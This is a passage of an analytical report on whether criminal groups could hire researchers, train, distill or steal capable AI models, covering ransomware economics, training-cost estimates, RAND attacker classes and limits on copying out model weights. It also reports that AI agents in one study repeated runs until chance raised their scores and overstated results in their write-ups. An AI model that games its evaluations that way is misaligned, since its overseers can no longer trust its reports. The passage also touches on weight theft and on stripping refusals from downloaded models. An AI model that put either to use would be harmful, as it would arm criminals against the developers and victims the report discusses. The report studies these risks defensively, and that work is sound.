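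### Could such an employer hire machine-learning researchers?

The average Conti salary was about $22,000 a year, and a well-paid coder earned $60,000 to $120,000. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several hundred thousand dollars, and some get millions. The security company Kaspersky found that dark web jobs don't necessarily pay more than legal ones, according to Reed (2023).

Groups pay much more for a few key people. ITPro's *Cyber criminal groups wooing hackers with seven-figure salaries and holiday pay* describes underground advertisements offering as much as $1.2 million. GG said YY received 10% of Black Basta's ransoms, and offered Mecor 5% plus a $100,000 bonus for the new ransomware. SecurityWeek reported that Black Basta took more than $100 million from 90 victims. If YY's 10% applied to all of it, he earned over $10 million.

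A top group could therefore match an AI company's offer to one or two researchers, but probably not to a whole team. The example core group in the previous section had $11.5 million a year left to spend. Eleven researchers at $1 million each would use up nearly all of it, leaving little to rent chips.

The legal risk also matters more to people with good alternatives. The United States offered up to $10 million for information on Conti's members, and in 2023 the United States and Britain sanctioned seven people by name, including developers and an administrator. GG was arrested abroad. A researcher who joined a ransomware group might have to give up foreign travel and any later job with an employer who checked backgrounds, and could never publish the work. Conti's openly criminal job advertisements in late 2021 also required Russian, which further limits who could be hired.

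Ransomware groups may find it harder to hire people they can trust than people with the right skills. GG hid his new ransomware from the programmer who had written the old one, and a researcher with access to a group's model and stolen data could sell or leak both. The leaders would also have trouble judging the researcher's work. When The Gentlemen discussed running their own uncensored model to sort stolen data, which would be easier than training a new model, one member admitted, "I have no idea how to do that, but I think it's possible."

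Criminals advertise for AI specialists. ReliaQuest's *Cybercrime Is Hiring*, a study of hundreds of underground job posts from January 2023 to July 2025, found that from the second half of 2024, recruiters sought AI experts to automate attacks. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports more offers to hire or partner with AI specialists since January 2026. Several of the recruiters wanted prompt engineers, who are skilled at giving instructions to existing models. Neither source describes a group looking for someone to train a model from scratch.

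Forum posts don't show all hiring, however. Closed groups can recruit privately, and one of Conti's advertisements was an ordinary-looking one for a data analyst. The same limit applies to work by researchers at Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde, who searched a database of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums. They concluded that most cybercriminals lack the skills or resources for real innovation, according to the University of Edinburgh. This is good evidence about the typical forum member but weak evidence about the best-funded groups.

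The legal job market could push more people toward crime. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dark Web Becomes a Safety Net for Displaced Tech Talent* describes Kaspersky research suggesting that layoffs and the automation of junior work are driving young technology workers into underground jobs. But these workers are mostly at the start of their careers, whereas AI companies are competing to hire experienced machine-learning researchers.

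### Ways around the hiring problem

A ransomware group might not need machine-learning developers who are willing criminals. The work is easy to disguise, because a security company could legitimately want a model that finds software flaws, and a law firm might want one that sorts documents. A freelancer could fine-tune an open-weight model for either purpose without learning who the client was. The criminal purpose of a large training project would be harder to hide from the people working on it. Even Conti's ordinary programmers wondered why their employer had no name and paid them in cryptocurrency.

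Criminal groups could also coerce technical staff, as Chen Zhi's compounds allegedly coerced scam workers. Force works best when a supervisor can count the results, such as messages sent or money received. A captive researcher could work slowly or sabotage a model, and the captors might never know. They could more easily force an engineer to keep servers running or install a downloaded model, because they would see at once whether the system worked.

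AI agents may reduce the need for staff. One Conti manager told a new tester to expect the same checks roughly every four hours, each time Microsoft updated its antivirus software. An agent could plausibly do much of that. Attackers have already given agents more demanding work. The group behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave agents stolen passwords and let them move through victims' networks, according to Markovic's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026). In another case, affiliates used AI workflows, which needed human approval, to target an estimated 62 organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). Sophos found forum members worrying that AI would take work away from people who write malware by hand.

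Fewer employees would mean lower costs and fewer people who could leak the chats, but someone would still have to catch the agents' mistakes. The administrator of The Gentlemen, who built his control panel with AI, warned that you have to understand the code well enough to correct it. Unless agents can also do AI research, a group that wants its own model still needs at least one specialist. A group with Mango's payroll of $164,800 a month, or about $2 million a year, could afford two researchers at about $1 million each.

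## Do criminal groups invent technology or adopt it?

A group that can afford specialists might still have no use for original research. Ransomware groups have mostly reused, bought or slightly improved what other people made. Their known research projects cost far less than training an advanced AI model would.

### Where ransomware tools come from

Ransomware uses published encryption methods of the kind that protect online banking, so its programmers don't need to invent their own. Most of their work goes into making the program fast, reliable and hard for security software to detect, and groups copy much of that work too.

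Several well-known ransomware groups have used code from other groups. DarkSide, which attacked Colonial Pipeline, shut down in May 2021, and a group called BlackMatter appeared two months later with very similar encryption code. LockBit used parts of BlackMatter's program in the version it released in mid-2022, and in early 2023 it released another version built on Conti's leaked code. In September 2022, a disgruntled programmer leaked LockBit's builder, the tool that generates a customized copy of the ransomware for each attack. Another gang, Bl00dy, was using it about a week later. By August 2023, the security company Kaspersky had collected 396 distinct LockBit samples, 312 of which came from leaked builders.

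Ransomware groups also reused code from Babuk, a group whose source code leaked in 2021. Two years later, the security company SentinelOne identified ten ransomware families that had used the code to attack servers that host many virtual machines. Groups also sell code. Hunters International, which appeared in 2023 after the FBI disrupted a group called Hive, said it had bought Hive's source code. Hive's members would also have had reason to say this if they had simply changed their name.

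The other tools follow a similar pattern. RansomHub, a leading group in 2024, wrote its own program for disabling security software, but the program relied on known flaws in legitimate drivers, and researchers had already published code showing how to exploit some of those flaws. The security company ESET later linked the program's use to affiliates who also worked for three rival groups. According to Krebs on Security, Conti set aside about $60,000 to get a licensed copy of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing network defenses, including half to pay a legitimate company to buy the license on Conti's behalf.

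Criminal groups invented the leak site, but it required no technology beyond a website. In late 2019 a group called Maze began publishing the files of victims who refused to pay, which put pressure even on companies that could restore their data from backups. Other groups copied the idea within months.

### Cl0p and other exceptions

Claims that cybercriminals are highly skilled deserve some skepticism. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, and argue that people have incentives to describe ordinary events this way. For example, a company that lost its customers' data looks less careless if the attack was sophisticated.

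The extortion group Cl0p is more innovative than most criminal groups. Since 2021 it has repeatedly used zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed, to steal data from many organizations at once. Coveware counts five such campaigns up to the end of 2025, most of them against file-transfer software. The last one used a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use for finance and other administration. Cl0p listed 116 organizations as victims in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from one the quarter before, according to ReliaQuest's *Threat Spotlight Ransomware and Cyber Extortion in Q4 2025*.

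| Software attacked | Year | Organizations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | 100 or more | about 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo | 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | – |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | 116 listed | very low | – |

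The shares are Coveware's estimates and rely on its own cases, so some victims may have paid even where it lists "none recorded". Coveware concludes that the economics got worse with each campaign. The share of victims who paid did fall each time, but the total paid probably didn't. In 2023 Coveware estimated that Cl0p might earn as much as $100 million from MOVEit because a few victims paid very large sums, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Clop Could Make $100m from MOVEit Campaign*. With 50 to 75 payers, that would be an average of $1.3 million to $2 million each. Earnings collapsed later, in the Cleo and Oracle campaigns.

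Cl0p evidently still thinks the method is worth using. In August 2026 it named more than 40 organizations, including Shell and Philips, as victims of a campaign against Windchill, a program for managing product designs (Kovacs, 2026, *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign*).

Cl0p appears to buy zero-days, but it also does some technical work of its own. Coveware describes buying a zero-day as the first step of the group's method, and the only reported price is the few hundred thousand dollars for the Accellion code. If the zero-days for all five campaigns cost about that much each, Cl0p spent perhaps $1 million to $2 million on them in five years. The investigations firm Kroll found server logs suggesting that Cl0p was testing ways to exploit the MOVEit flaw in July 2021, almost two years before the attack. Cl0p can apparently continue a project for that long,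 at least when it costs little and other campaigns are bringing in money.

Conti came closer to doing research. In 2022 Eclypsium, a company that specializes in the low-level software built into hardware, reported that leaked chats showed Conti's developers looking for undocumented commands in the Intel Management Engine, a small separate processor inside most Intel-based computers. The developers had working demonstration code, though Eclypsium knew of no attack that used it. The project built on published work by legitimate researchers. Conti had a six-person research team that cost only about $150,000 a year, but it isn't clear whether that team did this work.

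### Do criminals innovate only when they have to?

In their RUSI commentary, Lyne and MacColl argue that business models have driven cybercrime more than technology has. The malware behind the rise of ransomware in the late 2010s had much in common with banking malware that was nearly ten years old. What changed was how criminals made money from it:

- They attacked organizations, which could pay more than individuals.
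- People ran each attack by hand and fitted the ransom to the victim.
- Attackers specialized and sold services to each other.
- Some groups organized themselves like companies, which helped them grow.
- Cryptocurrency made large payments easy to collect.
- Brands gave victims some reason to believe that paying would work.

Cryptocurrency is a technology, of course, but criminals adopted it rather than invented it.

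Lyne and MacColl also argue that criminals innovate only when they have to, so a group whose phishing emails work will keep sending them. Lyne and MacColl therefore doubt that AI agents will spread widely among criminals unless existing methods become much less profitable. They note that even JadePuffer, an extortion operation that made heavy use of an agent, needed a person to direct it.

The business-model claim fits both Maze and Cl0p. The claim about timing, that criminals innovate when their profits are threatened, is weaker. Maze did create its leak site under such a threat, since victims with good backups had less reason to pay. But Cl0p began its mass thefts in early 2021, when ordinary ransomware was very profitable. Lyne and MacColl allow for this by saying that criminals also innovate when it increases profit, but that makes the claim hard to disprove, because a criminal business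 has little other reason to innovate. Criminals also don't seem to need a crisis to adopt cheap tools. Black Basta's members used ChatGPT while the group was taking in tens of millions of dollars. The argument works best for expensive or risky innovations, and training a model is both expensive and risky.

Ransomware profits may already be under enough pressure. Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) reported that 34% of victims paid in the second quarter of 2023, and by the end of 2025 the company's figure had fallen to about 20%. Attackers also claimed 50% more victims in 2025 for roughly the same total income. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the trend continued in the third quarter of 2026, with a record 2,830 victims, more active groups and fewer victims paying.

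Groups could respond without using AI. Coveware expects some of them to cut their overheads, find other ways to make money from access to networks, and go back to encrypting data, which puts more pressure on victims than theft alone. Cutting overheads would favor AI that replaces staff, but not a large research project.

Others expect AI to change more. In November 2026 Bob McArdle, who leads cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, called the last couple of years of ransomware "stagnant", with AI speeding up attacks without changing the overall process. He predicts that AI will transform ransomware in 2027 (Coker, 2026, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*). Britain's cyber security chief thinks AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in ransomware attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028 (Poireault, 2026, *NCSC Chief Warns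 of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*). Even if both are right, criminals could do all this with models that someone else trained.

### Six stages of a criminal innovation

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and uses case studies to explain what lets a new kind of crime start, grow and level off. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), the study of cybercrime forums mentioned in the previous section, lays out that explanation as six stages. The stages apply quite differently to a group that trains its own model than to one that uses a finished model.

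1. Preconditions are whatever must exist before the crime is possible. Large ransoms needed a payment system like cryptocurrency. For AI, the preconditions are mostly in place, because companies sell access to strong models and publish the weights of others.

2. Barriers to entry are the skills and resources a newcomer needs. Someone using a finished model needs an account, or a download and suitable hardware. Someone training one needs specialists and a great many chips, and a gang has to pay for them from its own profits. This lack of outside investors is why the authors, on their blog Light Blue Touchpaper, compare cybercrime to "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

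3. Routes to scale turn an experiment into a business. A supplier could rent out a criminal AI agent as core groups rent out ransomware, and Hughes and colleagues describe an extreme version, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that would let one person do the work of a group. The supplier could build it around an existing model, so this stage gives little reason to train one.

4. Bottlenecks slow growth. Hughes and colleagues point to dull work such as administration, customer management and cashing out. AI can probably help with the first two, and some groups already have chatbots that open negotiations. It helps less with cashing out, where the obstacles include exchanges' identity checks and frozen accounts. A smarter model wouldn't necessarily remove them.

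5. Weak defenders let the crime continue. Developers can cut off users of closed models but not of downloaded ones, and victims are often slow to install fixes. Defenders have AI too, though, so this stage could get harder for criminals.

6. Saturation eventually limits growth, for instance because criminals compete for the same victims. Ransomware may be close to this point if 50% more claimed victims really produced no more money. AI that only increased the number of attacks would then mostly move income from one group to another. Each group would still want it, to avoid losing its share.

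Training a model therefore becomes difficult at the second stage, while using a finished model is easy at that stage and meets its main limits later. The framework doesn't give a probability for either, or specify how high a barrier must be to stop a determined group. Its stages are also easier to fit to a crime that has already succeeded than to one that hasn't started.

### Will the pattern hold?

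History gives little reason to expect a ransomware group to train a large model. No known group has paid for research on anything close to that scale. Conti's research team was small, and Cl0p bought at least one of its zero-days after someone else had done the hardest work. Hughes and colleagues go further, saying that essentially nobody in the underground could develop a frontier model, though forums reveal little about groups that keep their research secret.

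If a criminal AI developer does appear, it may be a specialist supplier rather than a ransomware group. Hughes and colleagues give the example of EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with organized criminals until police broke into it in 2020. Specialist suppliers, not established gangs, developed services like this, mostly by adapting existing technology. Even a supplier selling to many gangs would be limited by how much its customers could spend in total.

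The same history suggests that criminals will pick up finished models quickly. Bl00dy took about a week to start using LockBit's leaked builder. The Aur0ra attackers used the agent in Cursor, a commercial coding tool, against ten targets, according to The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026). A stolen or newly published model might spread more slowly than a builder because a builder runs on an ordinary computer and a large model doesn't. In RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, George Balston writes that criminals are rapidly adopting AI. His claim is compatible with Lyne and MacColl's view that criminals rarely invent technology, but it counts against their expectation that agents won't spread until profits fall.

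AI could also weaken the pattern by making invention easier. Groups have bought and copied tools partly because building them took scarce skills and a lot of time. With AI help, the administrator of The Gentlemen built his control panel in only three days. Finding zero-days may be getting easier too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described criminals who were planning a mass attack with a zero-day in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login check. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit it, partly because the exploit code contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score.

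The AI-built exploit was less powerful than the Oracle flaw that Cl0p bought for a few hundred thousand dollars, which required no password, and the attack may never have worked. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented its use, and that mistakes in the criminals' code probably interfered too. Still, a group that can find flaws with a rented model has less reason to buy them, so ransomware groups may well become more inventive at hacking. Training a large model is a different problem, because cheaper programming doesn't lower the price of chips.

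## Could a criminal group train a capable model from scratch?

Chips are probably the largest expense in training a model, but a developer also pays for experiments, failed runs, data and staff, and the work takes time. Announced training costs usually include only the final run, which makes the whole project look several times cheaper than it is.

### What a headline price leaves out

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, then one of the strongest open-weight models. Its technical report put the training at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek noted in the report that this excluded its earlier research and its experiments with the model's design and data. The figure also excludes salaries, though many news stories treated it as the full cost of creating V3. In 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of turning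 V3 into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000, which covers only the extra training and not the cost of V3 itself.

The price of a final run is fairly easy to check. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each fragment of text. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations to dollars like this:

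cost = *C* / (*S* · *u* · 3600) · *p*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *S* is the chip's top speed per second, *u* is the fraction of that speed the developer achieves, and *p* is the price of a chip-hour. With the H800's standard top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, DeepSeek's figure implies that *u* was about a third. A less experienced team might manage 15%, the low end of the range that Denain and Wu assume, and would then pay about $12 million for the same run.

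AI companies spend more on experiments and other development work than on final training runs. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, compared three companies' spending on chips for research and development with the cost of their final runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. The share was 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they sold shares. The rest went to testing ideas at smaller scale, generating artificial training data, and training models that the companies never released.

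If V3's final run was a similar share of the total, the chips for the whole project cost between $25 million and $58 million. That range is rough because the shares cover everything a company released in a year, and MiniMax's share includes a costly video model. A criminal group could also skip some experiments by copying methods that others had already tested. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with such savings, but Z.ai was also catching up and its share was close to OpenAI's.

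The most expensive frontier training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. These estimates count the cost of the chips only for the part of their useful life that the run uses. A criminal group would more likely rent chips, and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that costs based on rental prices were about twice as high. The same study estimated that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-4.

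### The bill against the budget

The table below compares the 2024 cost of a project to build a V3-sized model from scratch with two budgets from earlier in the report. The example ransomware group has $11.5 million a year to spend, and the scam network has $70 million a year.

| Item | Cost | Share of ransomware group's yearly budget | Share of scam network's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $5.6 million | 49% | 8% |
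| Experiments and failed runs | $19–52 million | 170–460% | 27–75% |
| Data | $1 million | 9% | 1% |
| Ten researchers for a year | $10 million | 87% | 14% |
| Total | $36–69 million | 310–600% | 51–99% |

The data figure is a guess. Raw text costs almost nothing because free public collections hold about as much as DeepSeek used, but storing and cleaning it costs money. Ten researchers at $1 million each would be a very small team, since DeepSeek's report credits well over a hundred people.

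The ransomware group could therefore pay for the final training run but not for the work needed to make it succeed. The whole project would take three to six years of its income, and few groups last that long. Cl0p, with perhaps $40 million to $70 million a year, could afford the project in one or two years if it spent on almost nothing else. The scam network could afford it within a year.

None of them could pay for a frontier model. The $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 is more than 400 times the ransomware group's annual budget and about 70 times the scam network's, and spending has risen since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year. Chen Zhi's $15 billion in bitcoin would have covered OpenAI's 2024 research computing three times, but very few criminals have controlled that much money.

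### Chips, people and payments

DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used 2,048 chips and took a little under two months. That is a small cluster by industry standards. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-funded AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Thousands of other customers rent or own the rest, so a front company claiming to build a medical or legal model wouldn't look unusual.

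To get enough chips from a supplier, a criminal group would have to deal with sales staff, sign a contract and probably pay in advance. Stolen cloud accounts are a poor substitute, because chips normally have to share their results after every training step, and chips spread across many accounts may have only slow connections between them. For a model with 70 billion weights, one full set of updates at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes. Sending that takes about three seconds over a fast data-center link of 400 gigabits per second, and almost 19 minutes over a one-gigabit internet connection. Some newer methods exchange updates much less often, and in 2024 the company Prime Intellect used one to train a model across three continents, though that model had only 10 billion weights.

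Buying chips avoids dealing with a rental company but costs more upfront. At roughly $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $60 million and draw more than 2.5 megawatts, about as much as 2,000 American homes. U.S. export controls also bar sales of these chips to Russia, where many ransomware groups live, so a Russian group would have to pay smugglers. Scam networks may be better placed. U.S. prosecutors allege that Chen's associates put criminal proceeds into large bitcoin-mining businesses, which need warehouses full of specialized machines and a lot of electricity. Someone who has run such a business knows how to house and power many machines, although mining machines can't train a model.

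Paying is harder for criminals than for a startup with the same amount of money. Big cloud companies want a bank transfer or a card in the name of a real business, so the group would first have to launder millions of dollars into a company account and be able to explain the source. Some smaller suppliers accept cryptocurrency, but investigators can trace it. The chips would cost more than all the payments to initial access brokers that Chainalysis traced in 2025, making them the most conspicuous purchase in the ransomware business. If a supplier froze the account halfway through training, the group would lose its deposit, but it could resume elsewhere if it had already copied out its progress.

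A criminal group would also have to keep its team together. It would need to make payments on time for a year and give several people access to a file worth stealing, which would be hard for a group as disorganized as Conti or as distrustful as Black Basta.

### Cheaper ways to get a model

A group could train a smaller model. By the same arithmetic, the final run for a model with 4 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments of text would cost about $400,000. Even the example ransomware group could easily afford that, experiments included, but the model would be less capable. Small models can be very good at a single kind of task. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model to search for documents and answer research questions, and it performed about as well on ten tests as general models nearly 100 times its size. But they started with a model that could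 already do some of this, and their training raised its accuracy on live web searches from 27.5% to 38.2%. Nearly all of the saving comes from starting with a working model, which is not training from scratch.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to save on training. In September 2026 three U.S. security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's finding from earlier that year that MiniMax alone extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. Anthropic also counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

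A criminal group could afford that many answers. At 2,000 fragments per answer and $15 per million fragments, 13 million answers would cost about $390,000. Opening accounts faster than the developer closes them would be harder, though criminals are good at fraud. The greater problem is that distillation doesn't replace the rest of the work. MiniMax still spent $141 million on computing in a year. Like other fine-tuning, distillation also works best on a model that is already capable.

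Falling costs help more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. V3 is two years old, so the computing cost of matching it should have halved three times, from $25–58 million to about $3–7 million. With the same staff and data, the whole project would cost $14–18 million, most of it for the ten researchers. That is between one and two years of the example group's budget. The eight-month estimate is based on models released up to 2023, and a newcomer only gets the savings if its researchers know the newer methods. Still, a model at the level of V3 is coming within the means of the largest ransomware groups.

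### Could AI agents replace the researchers?

AI agents are already good at much of the engineering. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task they can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that public models now manage up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models were weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

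Planning experiments is closer to what a criminal group would need from a researcher. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each contestant described experiments to the same coding agent, which ran them on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The score was the chip time the best human needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed:

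*m* = *h*(human) / *h*(model).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert on each task, though the 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Frontier models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 with a human expert. Of the available results, this one most strongly suggests that a gang that can't recruit researchers could use AI in their place.

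The tasks were easier than real model development in one important way, because every contestant could quickly see each attempt's score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most adjusted or combined published methods, and none contained an invented component. The human submissions didn't contain any either, so this is weak evidence about whether models lag behind people.

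In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 chip-hours each to devise a training method that matched one human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results.

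The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because TasteVal mostly rewards getting more out of known methods, while Epoch AI asked for a new one. Other tests show the same difference. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents found better ways to correct model faults such as deception than 28 experienced researchers did in up to eight hours each. The agents could measure their success on standard tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions but made little progress toward answering them.

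A criminal group could follow DeepSeek's published account instead of inventing a method, so the agents' failure to devise a new one matters less to it than to a leading AI company. It matters more that, in Owen and Bye's experiments, newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still failed to match it fully. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Following a known method is evidently still hard for agents, even in experiments far smaller than a run on 2,048 chips.

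Misleading write-ups are also worse for a gang than for a company. Owen and Bye could catch the inflated scores because they knew the field. A ransomware boss without that knowledge would have to rely on the agent's report that a $5 million run was going well, which is a strong reason to keep at least one or two experts. The best agents also run on their developers' servers, where the developers can see the requests and close the account.

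METR's other recent study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows what agents can do for an organization that has experts. It concluded that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Anthropic has a large research staff and far more chips than any gang. Computing power is the limit criminals are least able to escape. It could become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

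Agents could plausibly shrink the team from ten researchers to two. The V3-level project would then cost roughly $6 million to $10 million at today's prices, within one year's budget for the example group. If agents keep improving at the rate TasteVal found, even the two remaining researchers may become unnecessary within a year or two.

### Why pay for what is free?

A ransomware group that managed all this would have a model about as good as V3, which anyone has been able to download since December 2024. Companies that spend more than $100 million a year on computing have since released better open-weight models. Training would make business sense only if the group's model beat the best free one by enough to repay the cost, and a group with a tenth of those companies' budget has no obvious way to do that. It could instead run a downloaded model on a rented eight-chip server for about $140,000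 a year and save millions of dollars.

Training from scratch would produce a model that never learned to refuse, but trying to remove the refusals from a downloaded model is far cheaper. A cautious group might also worry that a downloaded model contains a hidden flaw, although gangs that build ransomware from rivals' leaked code don't seem to worry much about hidden flaws.

The calculation would change if companies stopped publishing strong models. Criminals would keep the files they had already downloaded, so a new model would have to beat the last good free one. Suppose that free model had taken $200 million of computing to develop. If costs kept halving every eight months, matching it would cost $10 million after about three years. That assumes researchers would keep publishing the methods that make training cheaper, which is less likely once companies have stopped publishing their models.

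## Could a criminal group steal a leading model?

A group that can't afford to train a frontier model could try to steal one instead. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), but the finished model is a set of files, and a copy works as well as the original.

No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights has become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists none as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in 2026. But a thief and an embarrassed company could both have reasons to keep a theft quiet.

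### What a thief would have to take

A developer usually has several copies of a model's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organization RAND (2024) lists five settings that need protection: training, research on the trained model, use by the developer's own staff, the public service, and copies that another organization runs on its own machines. The public service is hard to isolate because it has to stay online for customers at all hours.

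Few employees need direct access to a model's weights. Most can work through software that sends requests to the model and returns its answers, without letting them copy the weights. Knowledge of how to build models is harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that such knowledge can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In 2024, U.S. prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers over roughly a year. But a ransomware group would gain little from documents like these, because it would still have to pay for the training. If it had the weights, it would need only chips to run the model and a description of the model's design, which it might be able to work out from the weights.

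The size of the files gives the developer a chance to notice a theft. The time needed to copy them out is

*T* = *S* / *r*,

where *S* is their size and *r* is the rate at which data can leave without anyone stopping it. A one-gigabit internet connection could carry the 1,000 gigabytes of a trillion-weight model in a little over two hours. If the developer blocked anything above 10 gigabytes a day, the transfer would take 100 days, and the model would be aging all the while.

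Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025 and called them preliminary. It expects to eventually set them so low that a thief deep inside its systems would struggle to steal the model before the company noticed. A second advantage for the defender, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), is that a model's output is fairly predictable because it is mostly text. But a popular service sends out so many answers that its normal traffic is heavy.

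### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by the resources they could put into a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hacker | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
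| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Each class has a matching security level, which describes a system that could probably stop it. Level 1 relies largely on standard commercial products. Level 2 applies the industry's best practices everywhere and keeps weights on servers, away from employees' laptops. Level 3, meant for crime syndicates, sharply reduces the number of people with access to the weights. It also requires two independent layers of defense and outside testers who act as dishonest employees. Level 4 isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

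RAND put insiders in class 3, even though they may have no money or hacking skill, because it judged that stopping them takes a similar investment to stopping the other attackers in that class. Level 2 is not designed to stop them.

The classes are based on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and collected 38 methods that could contribute to a theft. The experts scored how feasible each method was for each class. They judged eight methods infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states. The scores assume an average technology company with level 1 protection, so they don't measure a gang's chance of success against a leading AI developer.

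Even good protection can fail if enough groups test it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, fifty attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one theft. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which makes the result too high, because a developer that catches one intruder will usually fix the weakness before the next one arrives.

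Some ransomware groups could spend more than RAND assumes. The example core group had $11.5 million a year left after costs, and Cl0p had perhaps $40 million to $70 million. But money alone wouldn't put them in class 4, which assumes a hundred experienced people from several professions, as well as state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications. Conti had almost a hundred employees in mid-2021, but most were low-level coders and testers.

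### What developers say they can withstand

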